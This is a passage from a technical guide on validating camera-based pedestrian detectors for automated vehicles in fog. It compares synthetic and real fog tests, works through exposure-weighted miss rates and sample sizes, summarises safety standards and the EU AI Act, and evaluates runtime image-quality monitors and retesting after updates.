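Real test images can leak into training as well. *ICM*, for example, uses ACDC's 1,600 training images without their labels to adapt networks to bad weather, and 406 others to choose settings. This is legitimate for adaptation, but a network adapted this way has already been trained on real fog from the dataset, so only the remaining 2,000 images can be used as a fresh test.

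### A validation procedure

For the claim about pedestrians in fog, a validation could go as follows:

1. Freeze the network, its confidence cut-off and the camera's processing settings.
2. Record pedestrians in real fog while measuring visibility along the route, then record clear drives on the same roads with the same car.
3. Add synthetic fog to the clear drives at the visibilities measured in the real fog.
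4. Plot recall within 22 m against visibility for both sets, with confidence intervals that treat each drive as one unit.
5. Repeat the comparison in fog from other days and places, which nobody used to adjust the fog model.

The second step is difficult because even a test facility's settings can be wrong. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at CARISSMA, a German test site, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h of rain. A detector that first fails there at the 50 mm/h setting is therefore failing in about 31 mm/h of rain.

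In Xia and colleagues' own facility, a single setting labelled "drizzle" produced average rain intensities from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h, depending on which line a car would follow through the 2.4 m wide test area. The artificial rain also contained more small, slow drops than real rain of the same intensity. They therefore compare the drops along each line with about 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain, then check whether a lidar receives a similar number of points, with similar reflectivity, from a dummy 20 m away. This signal check is more thorough than most, but it doesn't test a detector, and the real samples go no higher than 20 mm/h.

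Fog has the same problem, because two fogs with equal visibility can contain droplets of different sizes. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) found in simulations that this difference affects lidar most in dense fog. "Real" fog data may also come from a fog machine, as in the lidar dataset *Fog-FWL* (2026) so far. The last step therefore requires data from natural fog in several places.

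Suppose recall in real fog is 0.98 at 150 m visibility and 0.90 at 50 m. In synthetic fog, recall is 0.98 and 0.95 at the same visibilities, and falls to 0.90 only at 35 m. The synthetic fog is then too mild at low visibility, where realism matters most. The engineer could treat synthetic fog at 35 m visibility as equivalent to real fog at 50 m, but only if the same correction works in the held-out fog. The correction should also work separately for each distance band and for dark and light clothing, because the detector can have the same average recall in two fogs but miss different people.

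To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, between recalls of 0.95 and 0.90, at the 5% significance level, the engineer needs about 430 independent pedestrians in real fog and as many in synthetic fog for each visibility tested. Comparing paired clear and synthetic frames cannot reduce the number needed in real fog. Few public datasets are likely to contain that many pedestrians within 22 m at a measured visibility of 50 m, so the engineer will probably have to stage the encounters with dummies on a closed road.

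## What the results can support in a safety case

A car may be unsafe even if its detector passes the pedestrian test in fog that closely matches real fog. The detector will also encounter dirt and low sun, and the manufacturer will probably update the network during the car's life. A safety case has to cover all of this, but a sensitivity result can support only some steps in the argument.

### A small safety argument

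UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It evaluates a product through its safety case, which must show that the system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). A claim that leaves out the environment is therefore incomplete. The table gives a small argument for the detector in the fog example.

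| Part | Content | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians in every distance band up to 22 m | A band with lower recall |
| Conditions | Speeds up to 30 km/h, visibility of at least 50 m, a clean lens, and fixed versions of the network and the camera's image processor | Driving outside any of these conditions |
| Evidence | Recall in each band at each visibility, for independent pedestrians in synthetic and real fog | Test images that also appeared in training |
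| Assumptions | The synthetic fog is as difficult as real fog, and the car recognises when visibility drops below 50 m | Fog with unusual droplet sizes, or a wrong visibility estimate |

Each assumption needs its own evidence. The first needs the comparison with real fog, and the second needs tests of the system that estimates visibility in the car.

The argument also covers only the detector. A recall of 0.95 allows it to miss one pedestrian in 20, so the safety case for the whole car has to show what protects that person. If a lidar detector also misses 5% of pedestrians, and the two detectors' misses are independent, both miss only one pedestrian in 400. But a dark coat in fog is difficult for both sensors to detect, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 20.

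### What each kind of result supports

A sensitivity test is most conclusive when the system fails. Repeated missed detections under permitted operating conditions refute the claim that the system detects objects reliably in those conditions, however the engineer chose the test settings. If the test used synthetic fog, the engineer only has to rule out that the system failed because the fog was unrealistic.

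Ranking two designs takes less evidence than proving that either is safe, but even the best all-round synthetic test for segmentation networks would rank two networks correctly only about three times in four.

A response curve in physical units can also support a limit on input quality. Suppose recall stays above 0.95 down to a visibility of 60 m and then falls. The manufacturer can't defend the original limit of 50 m, but it can restrict the car to visibilities above 60 m, plus a margin for measurement error.

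A sensitivity result on its own cannot support a claim about the overall failure rate, because the tests do not measure how often each condition occurs. It also cannot support a claim that the system is safe under factors the tests did not vary, or that the next version of the network will be safe.

### Weighting miss rates by exposure

An engineer can estimate an overall miss rate by multiplying the miss rate in each condition by that condition's exposure and adding the results. Exposure here is the share of pedestrian encounters that occur in the condition, rather than the share of driving hours, because people may stay indoors in bad weather. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

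| Condition | Exposure | Miss rate | Contribution to overall rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 95% | 1% | 0.950% | 80% |
| Light fog | 4.5% | 3% | 0.135% | 11% |
| Dense fog | 0.5% | 20% | 0.100% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.185% | |

Dense fog causes about 8% of the misses, although only one encounter in 200 takes place in it. A test with equal numbers of pedestrians in the three conditions would give an average miss rate of 8.0%, nearly seven times the operational figure.

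The same detector would have a different overall miss rate elsewhere. In a valley with 80% clear air, 10% light fog and 10% dense fog, it would miss 3.1% of pedestrians, and dense fog would cause about two thirds of the misses.

An overall target also gives developers little reason to fix a rare problem. The detector misses pedestrians 20 times as often in dense fog as in clear air, but halving the miss rate in dense fog would lower the overall rate by only 0.05 percentage points, about as much as lowering the clear-air rate from 1% to 0.95%. A safety case therefore needs a miss-rate limit for each permitted condition as well as for the average.

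Some misses also do more harm than others. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity. If a miss in dense fog did three times as much harm as a miss in the other conditions, dense fog would account for 22% of the risk instead of 8%. A planner that slows down in fog would reduce that share.

### What 972 passes prove

Suppose a system passes all 972 scenarios in a grid the size of NIST's first stop-sign test. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of passing n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 972 gives p = 0.31%, so an engineer might conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

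That conclusion requires the runs to be independent random draws from actual operation, and the runs in a grid are not. A third of NIST's scenarios had the densest fog, however rare such fog is on the road. A grid also omits values between its levels and any factor its designers left out. A system that fails whenever its lens is dirty could pass all 972 scenarios with a clean lens. If the lens were dirty in 2% of encounters, the true failure rate would be at least 2%, more than six times the supposed limit.

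*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that a test score carries over to operation only if the training data, the test data and the later inputs are independent samples from the same distribution. Adding rare, dangerous scenes to a test set therefore makes it better at finding failures but worse at estimating how often they happen.

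Random sampling has the opposite weakness. Of 972 random encounters from the fog example, only about five would be in dense fog, and five successes there show only that the miss rate is below 45%. The engineer could instead draw 324 random encounters from each of the three conditions. If the detector missed nobody, the bound for dense fog would be 0.92%. But the overall bound would be worse than 0.3%, because the clear-air rate could also be as high as 0.92%, which alone would contribute 0.87% to the overall rate.

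Even a valid bound of 0.3% on the failure rate is weak evidence of safety. A car that meets 100 pedestrians a day could fail about once every three days and still be within that bound. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the engineer would need about three million independent runs without a failure.

### What the standards and the law require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed. It lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes, and mentions the optical properties of the windscreen as relevant to a camera.

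Under the standard, fog is only a "potential" triggering condition until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Sensitivity tests can provide part of the evidence by showing that fog makes the detector miss people, and closed-loop tests can show what the car then does.

The manufacturer also has to specify acceptance criteria, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and validation targets for showing that the car meets them. One target ISO gives as an example is an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour. The standard covers known scenarios, unknown scenarios and the period after sale in separate clauses. Sensitivity tests contribute mainly to the clause on known scenarios.

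ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 and the older functional safety standard ISO 26262 to AI components. It offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project, with sections on categories of evidence, numerical targets, and virtual and physical testing. It does not prescribe detailed requirements, because AI has many uses in vehicles and the technology changes quickly, so an engineer can't comply just by reaching a certain mAP.

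The current edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument. It applies to driving without human supervision, but it also addresses human work such as maintenance. A safety case that relies on a clean lens should therefore specify who cleans it and how often.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the most specific to neural networks. Its first part, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview. The second, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A proof about variations of one image would not extend to images of a street the network has never processed. The third part, on statistical methods, is closer to most sensitivity tests but is still a draft.

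The table gives the status of each document in early December 2026.

| Document | Current version | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022 | ISO began a study for a new working draft in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and ISO plans a series of several parts |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | |
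| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Technical report, March 2021 | |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International standard, 2023 | |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | ISO/IEC closed voting in April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force, but not yet applicable | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

ISO has also begun a technical report on evaluating the safety of AI in vehicles, which DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* dates to June 2026.

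Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this.

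An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates, the first for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and the second for AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. A provider that follows these standards will have a presumption of conformity (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

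Article 15 will not apply directly to most car perception systems, even in 2028. The Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of the same annex, and for these it requires only that the European Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new approval rules. The Act's dates are therefore more relevant to systems that identify people from camera images than to car perception.

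### Recognising poor input

A claim limited to good input is useful only if the system can detect poor input. In the fog example, the car must detect when visibility falls below 50 m. A runtime monitor is a program that assesses sensor data during operation and triggers a response, such as slowing down or stopping, when the data become too poor.

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, keep the detector running on poor images but make it more cautious. Their monitor measures 12 properties of each image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A small network then calculates how typical this combination is of the detector's training images, as a log-likelihood L. Less typical images get a lower confidence cut-off:

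cut-off = ½ + ½ tanh(0.15(L − 33)), with a maximum of 0.7.

An image with L = 36 keeps the normal cut-off of 0.7. At L = 33 the cut-off is 0.5, and at L = 23 it is 0.05, so the detector outputs many boxes that it would otherwise discard.

| Detector | Recall: fixed, adaptive cut-off | Precision: fixed, adaptive cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.428, 0.474 | 0.996, 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605, 0.627 | 0.366, 0.349 |

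For YOLOv11, recall rose in 377 images and precision fell in 25. The gain is real but small, since the detector still missed more than half the pedestrians in an average image. Kees and colleagues compare their method only with a high fixed cut-off of 0.7. A fixed cut-off of 0.6 might have raised recall just as much without a monitor. Lowering the cut-off also can't recover a pedestrian if the network produces no box for them.

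The monitor rated images from the CARLA simulator as clearly different from real ones. A car with this monitor might therefore spend a whole CARLA test in its cautious mode, so the test would not measure its normal behaviour.

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) gives each image a health score between 0 and 1. A network estimates the severity s of each of 12 degradations from the image. The score is the product of the terms (1 − s)ʷ, where the weight w reflects how dangerous Aher considers each degradation. Fog has a weight of 1.30 and an obstructed lens 1.84. At a severity of 0.3, fog alone lowers the score to 0.63, an obstructed lens alone to 0.52, and the two together to 0.33.

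On artificially degraded KITTI images, the score's average error was 0.064. Aher set the monitor to warn when the score fell below 0.8, and counted the detector as failing once its mAP had dropped by 20%. The detector failed under seven of the 12 degradations, and the monitor warned before the failure in all seven. The average lead was 0.47 on a severity scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.10 for motion blur.

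The monitor also warned under the other five degradations, where the detector never failed. Lead time alone is a poor measure because an overly cautious monitor that warned at the slightest haze would have the longest lead. The formula largely determines the result, since a fog severity of 0.16 is enough to lower the score to 0.8.

On real images, the network identified fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, which is its success rate averaged over the categories. This is encouraging for a network trained only on synthetic degradations. The experiment did not test whether the network can predict when a detector will fail in such weather, which is harder than recognising the weather.

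A second dataset gives more reason for caution. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) contains ten clean driving clips of about four seconds each and 600 degraded copies, made by applying 12 degradations at five severities. A baseline network that predicts the same kind of health score had a correlation of only 0.339 with the correct values. Its scores averaged 0.380 for clean clips and 0.283 for degraded ones. Both averages are below 0.6, the level under which the earlier paper's scheme treats a score as critical and can justify stopping the car.

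Two clean night clips scored 0.149 and 0.181, lower than many of the degraded clips, so a car that relied on this monitor might not drive on a clear night. The average score rose from 0.388 at the lowest severity of sensor noise to 0.457 at the highest. The "correct" values come from the severity formula rather than from any detector's performance, so a perfect result on DRIVE-C would not prove that a monitor can predict missed pedestrians.

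Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, argue that developers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. Whether an input is familiar does not reliably indicate whether it is safe. A monitor that measures how typical an image is, like the one from Kees and colleagues, can miss a small patch of dirt that hides a pedestrian in an otherwise ordinary image. Kees and colleagues recognise this limit and plan to assess quality within individual boxes.

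### The cost of the monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor warns in 90% of dense-fog encounters and gives false warnings in 5% of all others. With the exposures in the earlier example, it warns in 5.4% of encounters, and only about one warning in 12 is due to dense fog. If the car stops at every warning and so avoids harm, misses fall from 1.185% to 1.04% of all encounters, mostly because those in dense fog fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. But the car also stops in one encounter in 18, nearly always unnecessarily.

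This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are unrelated to the detector's. But both use the same camera image, so the detector may do worst in the fog that the monitor fails to detect. If the detector missed every pedestrian in that fog, the remaining dense-fog misses would be five times as frequent as calculated. Engineers should therefore test the monitor and detector on the same images and report how often both fail.

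The monitor's measurement error also reduces how much the car can drive. If its visibility estimate can be up to 30% too high, the car has to stop whenever the estimate falls below 65 m, because the true visibility could then be below 50 m. If the estimate can also be 30% too low, the car may stop when the true visibility is 93 m and it could have driven safely. A needless stop on a fast road can itself cause a collision.

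A safety case should limit false warnings as well as missed ones, because too much caution can make a car useless. Kees and colleagues point out that on a completely corrupted image, their cut-off would fall so low that the detector would always find a pedestrian and the car would never move.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to the tested version of the system. Abrecht and colleagues assume in their analysis that the system undergoes no major change, such as a new type of sensor. But products and their surroundings change. Cameras age, and electric scooters appeared on streets when the class lists of many detection datasets were already fixed.

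An update can improve performance in the tested condition and still make the system worse overall. Suppose a new network halves the miss rate in dense fog from 20% to 10%, but raises it in clear air from 1% to 1.2%. In the exposure example, this raises the overall miss rate from 1.185% to 1.325%. A developer who repeated only the fog test would report a large improvement.

The engineer has to repeat the acceptance test for the new network in every distance band and at every visibility, with the new confidence cut-off, because the old network's 59 successes in a band are not a sample of the new network's behaviour. Running both versions on the same scenes shows which pedestrians the new network misses that the old one found. A new windscreen, image processor or radar setting calls for the same checks, because each changes the network's input. A monitor that measures how typical an image is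 of the training data also needs retraining when those data change.

Willers and colleagues warn that developers who reuse a test set end up optimising for it, and so overestimate performance. Developers should therefore keep some of the test data unused until the final check before each release. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, renewed validation, approval and deployment, so the safety case should define in advance which changes require which tests.

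### How much weight the evidence deserves

The main argument for relying on sensitivity tests is that dangerous conditions are rare. At the exposure rates in the fog example, a test fleet would need about 11,800 random encounters to collect 59 in dense fog. A fog test can produce all 59 directly, repeat them for each new version of the pipeline, and vary the visibility to find where recall drops.

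Engineers can also turn test results into a cautious estimate of the whole car's safety. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for automatic emergency braking in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They estimated a range for the detector's success rate in each group of similar driving states, rather than a single rate. Each range allows for the limited amount of test data and for differences between states within the group. A program called a model checker then found the lowest probability of staying safe consistent with all the ranges.

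They prove that, with high probability, this figure does not overstate the car's safety. In CARLA simulations with the YOLO11 detector, the figure was conservative, while those from simpler methods were not. But the proof covers only the conditions represented in the test data. In the model, each detection also depends only on the car's current state and random noise. Dirt that hides the same pedestrian in every frame would break this assumption unless the state included the dirt.

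Engineers can vary the wrong conditions in a sensitivity analysis. Willers and colleagues note that networks respond to patterns in pixel values rather than to human categories such as fog, so nobody can fully identify the critical rare situations in advance. This is why ISO 21448 requires a separate evaluation of unknown scenarios and continued observation after sale. Failures that tests have already found still count as evidence, and they still justify limits such as keeping the car out of fog in which its detector is known to fail.

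Another objection is that the overall miss rate of 1.185% combines too many uncertain steps. The exposures are estimates, and the fog may be synthetic. An engineer can account for the uncertain exposures by reporting a range. If dense fog makes up between 0.2% and 2% of encounters, with clear air making up the difference, the overall rate lies between 1.13% and 1.47%. An engineer can't correct for unrealistic fog this way, because the size of that error is unknown until someone tests the detector in real fog. Without that test, the 20% miss rate in synthetic fog is good reason to investigate dense fog, but a low miss rate there would not justify letting the car drive in dense fog.
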